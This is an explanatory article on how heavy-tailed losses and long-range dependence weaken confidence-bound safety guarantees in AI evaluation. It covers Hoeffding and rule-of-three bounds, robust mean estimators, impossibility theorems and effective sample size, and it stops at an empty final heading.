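# How heavy tails and long-range dependence undermine statistical safety guarantees

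## What does a confidence-bound safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A confidence bound is a limit computed from data. If its assumptions hold, the true value of the quantity being estimated lies within that limit with at least a stated probability. Engineers, doctors and financial regulators have long used such bounds to make claims about risk from limited data, and evaluators of AI systems now do the same. The evaluators run a system through test episodes, record the loss from each, and conclude with, for example, 95% confidence that the true average loss is below some level. The remaining 5% is the failure probability, δ, which is the chance that the bound is wrong even when its assumptions hold.

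Most of these bounds assume that extreme losses are very rare and that observations are nearly independent. Heavy-tailed losses violate the first assumption, and long-range dependence violates the second. The formula still produces a bound when these assumptions fail, but a 95% bound may then be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

### Ten thousand test episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent through 10,000 independent episodes and scores the loss in each from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome on the scale). The observed average is 0.030. The standard tool for asking how far above 0.030 the true average might lie is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. In the one-sided form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, applied to n independent losses between 0 and 1,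 it reads

P(true mean − observed mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.0122. The evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the true mean is at most 0.0422.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated evaluations. If many evaluators each ran their own 10,000 episodes, at most about one in twenty would publish an upper bound below the true mean. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. A system with a true mean of 0.04 might lose 0.04 in every episode, or lose nothing in 96 episodes out of 100 and cause the worst possible outcome in the other four.

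Lowering the failure probability δ from 5% to one in a million widens the margin only from 0.0122 to 0.0263, because δ enters the bound through a logarithm. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (Zhou, Wei and Zhang, 2024) sets out Chebyshev's older inequality, which uses only the variance. In the running example, it gives a margin of about 0.022 at 5%, which is tolerable, but 5 at one in a million, which is useless on a scale that ends at 1. The margin stays useful at very small failure probabilities only if the chance of a large error falls exponentially, and that depends on the tails.

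### When the record is clean

Evaluators often see no failures at all, which allows a tighter bound. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 ≈ 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. Ten thousand episodes without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 0.0003 with 95% confidence, about one-fortieth of the upper bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same record.

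Work on language models now uses the same arithmetic. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It starts from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact version of the calculation that works for any number of failures. Independence is easy to arrange here because every answer is a fresh random draw, but the bound covers only that prompt.

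Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no harm, to keep the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Rarer harms are much harder to test for. When comparing a harm rate of one in 1,000 with half that rate, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve its odds relative to a rate half as large. These figures assume roughly independent trials, and they apply to a deployed system only if the test prompts represent its real use.

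*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for dangerous tasks with several steps, what a clean test record certifies also depends on how the deployed system behaves. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent failed all ten of its test attempts at each one. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent would complete the whole task with probability at most 1 in 100. By the paper's analytic bound, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both numbers rest on the paper's transport assumption, which the test does not check, that the success probabilities measured in the test are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened before.

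### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows where tails and dependence matter. It uses the moment generating function E[exp(sX)], which is the average of exp(sX) for a loss X and a positive number s. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the amounts by which each episode's loss differs from its true mean, and let S be their sum.

1. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a positive quantity is large by means of its average. Applied to exp(sS), it gives P(S ≥ nt) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(sS)].
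2. For independent episodes, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so E[exp(sS)] = E[exp(sX₁)] × … × E[exp(sXₙ)].
3. Each Xᵢ lies within a range of length 1. A lemma of Hoeffding's, stated in TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality*, then makes each factor at most exp(s²/8).
4. The bound is now exp(ns²/8 − snt). Choosing s = 4t makes it as small as possible and leaves exp(−2nt²).

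Steps 1 and 3 use the tail assumption. If the moment generating function is infinite, step 1 shows only that a probability is less than infinity, which is always true. The more serious error for a safety claim is the opposite one, an observed mean that is too low. The proof for that error reverses the signs. If losses cannot fall below zero, the reversed exponential average is always finite, so that side is less fragile. But without a known maximum loss, the margin depends on the average squared loss, which may be enormous or infinite and is hard to estimate from a test record until the rare large losses have occurred.

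Step 2 requires independence. If the 10,000 episodes were all copies of one episode, S would be n times X₁, the expectation would not factor into a product, and the bound would weaken to exp(−2t²), which is the bound for a sample of one. Some dependence is harmless. Zhou and colleagues point to inequalities by Azuma and McDiarmid that replace independence with weaker conditions, for instance that each deviation averages to zero given everything before it.

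Bounds based on records with no failures also assume independence, since (1 − p)ⁿ multiplies probabilities across independent trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example in which this assumption fails. A hidden factor, fixed at the start of each campaign, makes all the agent's attempts succeed with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise makes them all fail. In a new campaign, any single attempt therefore has a 1% chance of success. Multiplying the probabilities for two steps suggests that a two-step task succeeds once in 10,000 campaigns, but it actually succeeds once in 100.

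The bound covers the average of the true means during the test, and its proof does not require every episode to have the same distribution. Applying the bound to next month's deployment requires the further assumption that the true mean has not risen since the test.

### Light and heavy tails

A random quantity is light-tailed, or sub-Gaussian, if its extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of some fixed variance. Formally, if X is the quantity minus its mean, then there is some fixed σ such that E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2) for every s. Adult height is a close example, and most men are within ten inches of the average. Any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum is also light-tailed.

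A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, give an equivalent definition that fits the proof above: the moment generating function is infinite for every positive s. Household wealth is a standard example. (Their textbook uses "light-tailed" for everything that is not heavy-tailed, including the exponential distribution, which is too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. Here the word keeps its narrower sense.)

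For many heavy-tailed quantities, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. A loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer if the index is 2, but only ten times rarer if it is 1. Under a normal distribution, moving from 2 to 20 standard deviations above the mean cuts the chance of a larger value from about 1 in 44 to about 3 in 10⁸⁹. According to *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025), the mean is infinite when the index is 1 or below, only the variance is infinite when it is between 1 and 2, and the classical central limit theorem applies when it is above 2. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that some heavy-tailed families, including the log-normal, have no such index.

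Experts disagree about which kind of tail to expect. Zhou and colleagues write that most real-world data in machine learning are light-tailed. Nair and colleagues think heavy tails are unsurprising, since multiplying random quantities together, or taking the largest of several, readily produces them. They also recount how better statistical analysis overturned early claims of heavy tails in the structure of the internet and of power networks. The tail of any particular loss therefore has to be determined from data, and a test that happened to contain no extreme values is poor evidence about it.

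### Failure rate and severity

Whether heavy tails matter depends on what the evaluator averages. A failure rate is an average of zeros and ones, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. If the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three hold for it however severe the individual failures are. Severity, cost and reward can range over many orders of magnitude and can be heavy-tailed.

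Every real loss arguably has some maximum, if only the wealth of the world, so the inequality still applies in principle. But the margin grows in proportion to the range of possible losses. If the worst episode could cost a billion dollars, the margin of 0.0122 in the running example becomes 12.2 million dollars per episode.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates the error that results when an analyst uses the rate of failures in place of their severity. If a failure is any loss above 10,000 dollars and one episode in 1,000 fails, multiplying the threshold by the failure rate gives an expected cost of 10 dollars per episode. That estimate is nearly right for light-tailed losses when the threshold is high. For a power law with tail index α, the true figure is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1). With an index of 1.15, a value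 Taleb uses for illustration, the factor is about 7.7 and the expected cost is about 77 dollars. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) also points out that fattening the tails makes events beyond one standard deviation less frequent but more consequential, so a developer who tracked only the number of such events would see an improvement.

Two measures from finance differ in whether they reflect the size of the worst losses. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss level exceeded with a stated small probability. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases. Suppose an episode costs 10 dollars with probability 95%, 100 dollars with probability 4% and 10,000 dollars with probability 1%. The 5% VaR is 10 dollars, and the 5% CVaR is 2,080 dollars. If the worst outcome instead costs a million dollars,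 the VaR is still 10 dollars, but the CVaR rises to 200,080 dollars.

### Memory and change

Dependence also affects estimates of the failure rate, even though each outcome is only a zero or a one. Failures can arrive in clusters, and a hundred of them may have a single cause, such as one software update or one group of attackers.

Statisticians usually describe memory in a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Daily failures of a fixed model serving a steady population of users might be stationary, but not if the developer opened the model to a new market. A series has weak, or short-range, dependence if the correlation between observations fades fast enough that its sum over all time gaps is finite. For example, if the correlation halves with each step, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. With long-range dependence, or long memory, the sum is infinite.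 This happens when the correlation falls as one over the square root of the gap, which leaves it at 0.1 after a hundred steps. *A brief history of long memory* (2014) traces the idea to hydrological records from the 1950s, whose range grew anomalously with time, and to Benoit Mandelbrot, who later proposed the first stationary model that could explain them.

The Hurst exponent, H, measures this memory. It is 1/2 for short memory and closer to 1 for longer memory. The typical error of an average of n observations shrinks as n to the power H − 1, so averaging 10,000 observations cuts the error about a hundredfold when H is 1/2 but only about tenfold when H is 3/4. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

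### Where these bounds are in use

Some algorithms act on confidence bounds directly. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a margin like Hoeffding's to each option's observed mean and choose the option with the highest total. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the regret guarantees of several such algorithms to one probabilistic condition, that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. The rest of the analysis is deterministic, so the guarantee depends on the bounds being valid. Krishnamurthy adds that Hoeffding-type margins do not apply to heavy-tailed rewards, which require robust estimators such as truncated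 means.

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error under a limit on cost. A designer may let a new policy run only if an upper bound on its average cost stays below that limit. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that update themselves, with simultaneous bounds on the gain, the failure probability and the regression from each candidate change. To check many candidates at once, the designer divides δ among them, which does not require independence and increases the margin only modestly. With 100 candidates, the margin in the running example grows from 0.0122 to 0.0195.

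The error bars on published AI evaluations usually come from the central limit theorem, which gives a margin of 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of n. For a 3% failure rate over 10,000 episodes, the margin is ±0.0033. This is narrower than Hoeffding's margin, but it is only a large-sample approximation, and its usual form also assumes independence.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build prediction ranges that cover the truth at a chosen rate, and it makes no assumption about tails. Given 999 past errors, a range that extends on each side of the prediction by the 950th smallest error will cover the next case at least 95% of the time, as long as that case is statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. Heavy-tailed errors can make the range very wide, but they don't reduce its coverage below 95%. The guarantee limits how often the range misses, not by how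 much. A change in the environment, or dependence that makes the order of the cases matter, can break the guarantee.

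## What happens to a bound on average loss when losses are heavy-tailed?

Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of one million dollars with probability one in a million per episode, and otherwise causes no loss. Its true average loss is 1 dollar per episode. An evaluator who runs 10,000 independent episodes sees no loss about 99% of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. The observed mean and standard deviation are then both 0, so the usual 95% confidence interval has zero width and excludes the true mean. In the other 1% of tests, there is usually a single loss, which gives an observed mean of 100 dollars and an interval from −96 to 296 dollars. The 95% interval therefore contains the true mean in only about 1% of tests.

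Strictly speaking, this loss is light-tailed because it has a maximum, but the evaluator does not know that maximum. An evaluator who knew that no loss could exceed one million dollars could multiply that figure by the rule of three's limit of 0.0003 to get a valid but loose bound of 300 dollars on the mean. If the maximum is unknown, the clean record fits a one-in-a-million loss of a billion dollars equally well, and the mean would then be 1,000 dollars.

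### Why no procedure escapes the problem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no formula gives a useful confidence interval for a mean without some restriction on the tail. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a modern statement. Suppose outcomes have no upper or lower limit, and an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Then it also contains every other number with at least that probability, so it cannot have finite length.

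The argument is short. For an upper limit on a mean loss, it goes as follows.

1. Take any loss distribution P, any sample size n and any number m, however large.
2. Build a second distribution Q, which follows P with probability 1 − q and produces one huge loss with probability q. However small q is, some size of loss gives Q a mean of m.
3. With probability (1 − q)ⁿ, a sample of n from Q contains no huge loss and looks exactly like a sample from P. This probability approaches 1 as q shrinks.
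4. A valid 95% procedure must give a limit of at least m in 95% of samples from Q. It must therefore do so in almost 95% of samples from P, and letting q shrink to zero removes the "almost".
5. Since m was arbitrary, the limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even if P is a loss of exactly zero in every episode.

Knowing only that the variance is finite does not help, because Q has a finite variance whenever P does. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes from the theorem that mean estimation is impossible unless the analyst knows a numerical upper bound on some moment in advance.

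A large sample doesn't help by itself either. By the central limit theorem, the usual error bar becomes accurate as the sample grows, but how quickly depends on the distribution, and no single sample size is enough for all distributions. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals that are valid at every sample size and whose coverage approaches exactly the stated level as the sample grows. It too needs moment conditions to get around the impossibility theorem.

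If losses cannot be negative, a rare huge loss can still raise the mean without appearing in the sample, but no unseen loss can pull the mean below zero. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) uses only nonnegativity to make finite-sample inference possible, and notes that methods which control the upper tail need a known range, a variance bound or a tail condition. Markov's inequality gives a crude lower bound on the mean. The observed average is 20 or more times the true mean at most 5% of the time, so an evaluator who observes an average of 40 can state with 95% confidence that the true mean is at least 2. Without an assumption about tails, a test can therefore show that a system is harmful on average, but not that it is safe on average.

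### How far the ordinary average can overshoot

The usual extra assumption is a bound on the moment of order 1 + ε, which is the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε), where X is the loss, μ is its true mean and 0 < ε ≤ 1. When ε = 1, this moment is the variance. A power law with tail index α has finite moments of every order below α, so losses with an index of 1.6 have infinite variance but a finite moment of order 1.5.

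Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, worked out what such a bound, v, is worth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ordinary average exceeds the true mean by no more than

(3v / (δnᵉ))^(1/(1+ε)), where nᵉ stands for n to the power ε.

They also showed that this has the right order of magnitude: for some distributions the average really does behave this badly. Robust estimators, which limit the influence of extreme observations, achieve

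v^(1/(1+ε)) · (c · log(1/δ) / n)^(ε/(1+ε))

for some constant c. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows. The difference lies in δ, since the average's error grows as a power of 1/δ and the robust estimator's only as a power of log(1/δ).

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses Chebyshev's inequality to give the ordinary average a margin of error of σ/√(nδ), where σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of samples and δ is the failure probability. It notes that this margin is essentially the best available when only the variance is finite. With a variance of 1, a million samples and a failure probability of one in a million, the margin is 1, so the guaranteed error is as large as the standard deviation of a single observation. Catoni's estimator, described below, reduces the margin to 0.0054, which is what the same calculation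 gives for normally distributed data.

A simple example shows how the average can fail this badly. Suppose the loss is one million with probability one in a trillion, and otherwise zero. The variance is 1 and the true mean is one millionth. In a million samples, the large loss appears once with probability of about one in a million, and the observed average is then 1. Large errors in heavy-tailed averages typically arise this way, from a single very large loss rather than from many moderate deviations in the same direction.

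When the variance is infinite, every estimator's margin shrinks more slowly as the sample size n grows. At ε = 1 the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. At ε = 0.5 it shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times the data, and at ε = 0.1 it takes 2,048 times. Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound, so no estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. If the moment of order 1.5 equals 1, then with the same million samples and δ, the ordinary average can overshoot by 100, the truncated mean described below has a margin of about 0.1, and no estimator can guarantee an error much below 0.024.

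### Underestimates are less of a problem

In all these examples the average is too high. A safety claim goes wrong when the average is too low, and for losses that cannot be negative, recent work gives a much better result. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove a general inequality that covers the ordinary average of independent losses. Write p for 1 + ε and M for a known upper bound on the average of Xᵖ. This moment is about zero, not about the mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

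true mean ≤ observed mean + M^(1/p) · ( (p/(p − 1)) · ln(1/δ) / n )^((p−1)/p).

The failure probability enters the bound only through a logarithm, even when the variance is infinite. The proof is like Hoeffding's with the signs reversed. It uses the inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + uᵖ/p, which holds for every u ≥ 0. Setting u = βX and averaging both sides bounds the average of e^(−βX), for any positive β, using only the mean of X and its moment of order p. Choosing β to minimize the result gives the bound.

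For a million samples, a failure probability of one in a million and a moment bound of 1, the margin is 0.0053 at p = 2 and 0.035 at p = 1.5. In the opening example, the average squared loss is one million. An evaluator who knew that figure could add a margin of 24.5 dollars to an observed mean of zero and state with 95% confidence that the true mean is no higher. This bound is correct, but the usual error bar is wrong because it uses the variance of a sample that does not contain the event responsible for nearly all the variance.

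Eshima and colleagues conclude that robust estimators are not always necessary for one-sided guarantees. They remain useful when overestimates are also harmful. For example, a developer measuring an agent's benefits may approve the agent because of one windfall. Errors in either direction can also matter when comparing two systems or estimating gains net of losses.

### Three robust estimators

The truncated mean is the simplest. The evaluator fixes δ, ε and a bound u on the average of |X|^(1+ε), then sets the cutoff for the t-th observation at (ut / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)). The evaluator replaces any observation beyond its cutoff with zero and averages all n values, including the zeros. In the running example of a million samples with u = 1 and ε = 1, the cutoff rises to about 269 at the last sample.

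Truncating at a cutoff B introduces a bias of at most u/B^ε, because |X| is smaller than |X|^(1+ε)/B^ε wherever |X| exceeds B. With B = 269, this limit is 0.0037. The remaining observations have a known range, so Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but also uses the variance, bounds the random error in their average. A higher cutoff would reduce the bias but increase the random error, and the formula balances the two. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that uses half of the data to set the cutoffs and clips the other half to them. With a million samples and the same δ, the cutoffs are about the 85th largest and 85th smallest values in the first half. This variant also tolerates some deliberate corruption of the data.

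The median of means works differently:

1. Divide the data into k blocks of equal size, where k is 8 · ln(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Compute the ordinary average of each block.
3. Report the median of these averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of m observations is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k block averages can lie further away only if at least half of them do. Each block counts as a one if its average is that far off and a zero otherwise, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the probability is at most e^(−k/8). In the running example, there are 111 blocks of about 9,000 observations, and the margin is 0.021. A single enormous loss distorts the average of only one block.

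The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Olivier Catoni's estimator first passes each difference through a function ψ that is nearly a straight line for small values and grows only logarithmically for large ones. One choice is ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). The evaluator chooses a scale a from n, δ and a bound on the variance, then solves for the y at which the sum of ψ(a(Xᵢ − y)) is zero. In the running example, a difference of 1 counts almost in full, while a difference of one million counts as roughly 3,100. The logarithm helps the proof because it keeps the exponential of ψ(x) at or below 1 + x + x²/2, whose average requires only a mean and a variance. The exponential argument therefore works even when the moment generating function of X is infinite.

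The table gives each estimator's margin for a million samples, a second moment of 1 and a failure probability of one in a million.

| Estimator | Margin | What the evaluator must supply to compute the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, error in either direction | 1 | Nothing |
| Ordinary average, upper limit on the mean of non-negative losses | 0.0053 | Nothing |
| Truncated mean | 0.015 | δ, ε and a bound on the moment about zero |
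| Median of means | 0.021 | δ |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.0054 | δ and a bound on the variance |

Catoni's estimator has the best possible constant, but in this form it requires a finite variance. The truncated mean and the median of means still work when the variance is infinite.

### What the evaluator has to know in advance

A safety claim requires more than the last column of the table shows. An evaluator can compute a median of means or an ordinary average without knowing any moment, but needs ε and v to give an error margin for either.

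We cannot get these numbers from the data. The sample variance is itself an average of squared losses, and squaring makes the tail heavier. If losses have a tail index of 3, their squares have an index of 1.5. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through a corollary of the 1956 theorem, which is that the variance is "uncontrollable": for any formula that computes an upper limit on the variance from data, there are distributions for which the limit is almost certain to be too low. As before, this is because a rare event can dominate the variance and never appear in the sample.

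If the assumed moment bound is wrong, the certified limit on average loss can be far too low. Suppose the evaluator in the opening example assumes an average squared loss of one million, but the rare loss is actually a billion dollars. The true mean is then 1,000 dollars, but in 99% of tests the evaluator would certify that it is at most 24.5 dollars.

Learning algorithms face related limits. *$(\epsilon, u)$-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) proves that an algorithm that is not given either ε or the moment bound cannot in general match the regret of one that is given both. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) finds that no single policy is optimal at every moment order.

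The bound therefore has to come from outside the test, sometimes from the system's design. If an agent can spend only from an account that never holds more than $10,000, its direct spending losses have a known maximum, though the harm it causes by other means does not. Otherwise, the evaluator has to argue for a bound from similar systems or from knowledge of how losses arise. Tail diagnostics can help expose a bad assumption in that argument.

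The evaluator must also choose the failure probability δ before computing a robust estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no single estimator can achieve the light-tailed error rate at widely different values of δ for every distribution with a finite variance. So an evaluator cannot compute one robust estimate and claim the best available margin of error at 95%, 99% and 99.9999% confidence. Extra information about the distribution relaxes this limit. For instance, if the third moment is finite, a median of means with a number of blocks proportional to √n works for a wide range of failure probabilities at once.

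### When the mean is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or below, there is no finite average loss to bound, but the estimators still return numbers. Suppose losses start at 1 and the chance of a loss exceeding x is 1/x. The average of all losses up to a cutoff B, counting larger ones as zero, is the natural logarithm of B. This is 5.6 with a cutoff of 269 and 13.8 with a cutoff of one million, so the estimate depends on the evaluator's choice of cutoff. The median of means has the same defect, because it keeps rising as the blocks get larger.

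The bound weakens before the tail index reaches 1, because the robust margin stops shrinking with n as ε approaches zero. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) notes that a finite first moment alone does not imply a universal rate of the form n to some negative power.

Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is always finite, but the maximum may determine the mean. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/√x, and losses are capped at C, the mean is 2√C − 1. A cap of one million gives a mean of about 2,000, and a cap of one trillion gives about two million. An evaluator who is unsure whether the worst case is a million or a trillion is therefore unsure of the mean by a factor of about a thousand, however many ordinary episodes the test contains. In such cases it makes more sense to report, for example, the rate of losses above a threshold, or the average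 loss with every loss capped at a stated level. Hoeffding's inequality applies to both.

### Do robust estimators hide the losses that matter?

An obvious objection to using these methods in safety work is that they discount extreme losses, the losses a safety assessor most wants to know about.

In the opening example, with an average squared loss of one million, 10,000 episodes and δ at 5%, the truncated mean's largest cutoff is about 58,000 dollars. If the million-dollar loss occurs during the test, the estimator replaces it with zero, and the evaluator reports the same estimate as if the loss had not occurred.

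The result is still valid as a statement about the mean. Under the moment bound, losses above the largest cutoff can contribute at most about 17 dollars to the mean, and the margin of 69 dollars allows for the bias at every cutoff. The true mean is 1 dollar, and an ordinary average of 100 dollars would be a much worse estimate of it.

But the validity depends on the moment bound, and the discarded observation is evidence about that bound. If the average squared loss is at most one million, the chance of a million-dollar loss in any one episode is at most one in a million, so the chance of seeing one in 10,000 episodes is at most 1%. An evaluator who does see one should doubt the assumption before trusting the estimate. Data can count against a moment bound, even though they can never establish one. For non-negative losses, a simpler option is to base the upper limit on the ordinary average.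 That limit rises from 24.5 dollars after a test with no losses to 124.5 dollars after a test with a single million-dollar loss, as an assessor would want.

The objection is right, though, that even a correct bound on the mean constrains the worst cases only weakly. For non-negative losses, a bound m on the mean implies only that the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, the 1% CVaR, is at most 100m. If m is $24.5, that limit is $2,450, and the corresponding limit for the worst one in a million cases is $24.5 million.

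The moment assumption limits the probability of a billion-dollar loss to one in a trillion, which is more informative here than the estimate. But that limit comes from the evaluator's assumption, not from the test. Estimating the worst cases directly is harder than estimating the mean. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Manupriya and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical behaviour of CVaR under heavy-tailed data as still poorly understood.

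### When the data also choose the system

So far the evaluator has tested one fixed system. Developers more often use data to choose a system, by training it or by picking the best of several candidates. The chosen system's average loss on that data then tends to be lower than its true average loss. Generalisation bounds limit the size of this gap.

The dependence on δ matters even more here, because the developer has to divide δ among the candidates. With a million samples, a second moment of 1 and an overall failure probability of one in a million, dividing δ among 100 candidates raises the Chebyshev margin from 1 to 10, but raises the one-sided margin for non-negative losses only from 0.0053 to 0.0061.

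In 2019, Holland's *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* made the same comparison for PAC-Bayesian bounds. These bounds apply to a randomised choice among models and include a penalty that grows as the choice departs from a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds for heavy-tailed losses grew as a power of 1/δ. Holland obtained logarithmic growth by replacing the ordinary average with a robust estimator, assuming known bounds on the first three moments.

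Later work has weakened the assumptions. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, requires only a bounded moment of order 1 + ε and derives several types of bound in which the gap shrinks as n to the power −ε/(1+ε), the same rate as for estimating a single mean. Eshima and colleagues extend the one-sided result to infinitely many candidates and keep the ordinary average. Their bound adds a term for the Rademacher complexity of the candidates, which measures how closely the best-fitting candidate's losses can match random coin flips. A bounded moment does not ensure that this term shrinks, or even that it is finite, so a very flexible class of models may get no useful guarantee. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) applies a robust estimator, the median of means, to a whole class of functions at once.

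Other bounds depend on the learning algorithm instead of the set of candidates. *Stability beyond Bounded Differences*, by Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, uses algorithmic stability, which is how little the result changes when one training example changes, and assumes only a finite moment. Eshima and colleagues point out that when the variance is infinite, the resulting concentration inequality gives a probability of large errors that falls only as a power of their size. One-sided bounds avoid this by using the fact that losses cannot be negative. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* measures how strongly the trained model depends on its data, and bounds the expected gap even when the variance is infinite. If that dependence is infinite, the bound still holds but gives no information.

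*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies AI training when the rewards have sub-Weibull tails, which can fall more slowly than an exponential but always fall faster than any power law. All moments of these rewards are finite, but the standard methods based on the moment generating function still fail, so the paper develops replacements. *Non-Asymptotic and Non-Lipschitzian Bounds on Optimal Values in Stochastic Optimization* (Tong, Liu and Royset, 2025) derives confidence bounds under heavy tails for a related quantity, the lowest average loss that any decision could achieve.

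## How much evidence is left when observations depend on one another?

Robust estimators limit the effect of extreme losses, but their margins still assume independent observations. When many losses share a cause, the average of a million of them can be less precise than the average of 20 independent ones.

### Effective sample size

Take n losses from a stationary series, each with variance σ², and let ρₖ be the correlation between losses k steps apart. The variance of their sum is the total of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs. Of these, n pair a loss with itself and contribute σ² each, while 2(n − k) pair losses k steps apart and contribute ρₖσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

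(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/n) · ρₖ], where k runs from 1 to n − 1.

The effective sample size is n divided by the bracket, which equals 1 when losses are independent. It has a simple form for three patterns of correlation.

Suppose every pair of losses in a group of n has the same positive correlation ρ, perhaps because all the episodes ran on one software version or because test questions share a source text. The effective sample size is then n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

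In a first-order autoregression, each loss's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation between losses k steps apart is φᵏ, and these correlations add up to φ/(1 − φ) over all k ≥ 1. For large n, the dependence multiplies the variance of the sample mean by about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so the effective sample size is a fixed fraction of n, about (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

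Under long memory, the bracket keeps growing with n. The variance of the average falls only as n to the power 2H − 2, as Feutrill and Roughan note in *Convergence of Conditional Entropy for Long Range Dependent Markov Chains* (2021), so the effective sample size is about n to the power 2 − 2H. This formula is exact for fractional Gaussian noise, the usual textbook model, and correct to within a constant factor for other long-memory series. With H = 0.9, the effective sample size is n to the power 0.2, so a million observations are worth about 16 independent ones. Reaching 32 takes 32 million observations, and reaching 100 takes ten billion.

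The last column of the table applies these figures to a 3% failure rate over 10,000 episodes, using the margin of error from the central limit theorem as a rough guide.

| Dependence | Worth of 10,000 observations | Worth of 1,000,000 | 95% margin on a 3% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | ±0.003 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.9 | 526 | 52,600 | ±0.015 |
| Long memory, H = 0.75 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.033 |
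| Equal correlation, ρ = 0.01 | 99 | 100 | ±0.034 |
| Long memory, H = 0.9 | 6 | 16 | ±0.13 |

Heavy tails can produce long memory. Feutrill and Roughan study Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the current one. If the time a chain takes to return to a given state has a power-law tail with index α between 1 and 2, then H = (3 − α)/2, so α = 1.2 gives H = 0.9. A chain with finitely many states cannot have long memory, because the influence of its starting state decays exponentially.

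### Weak dependence is hard to verify

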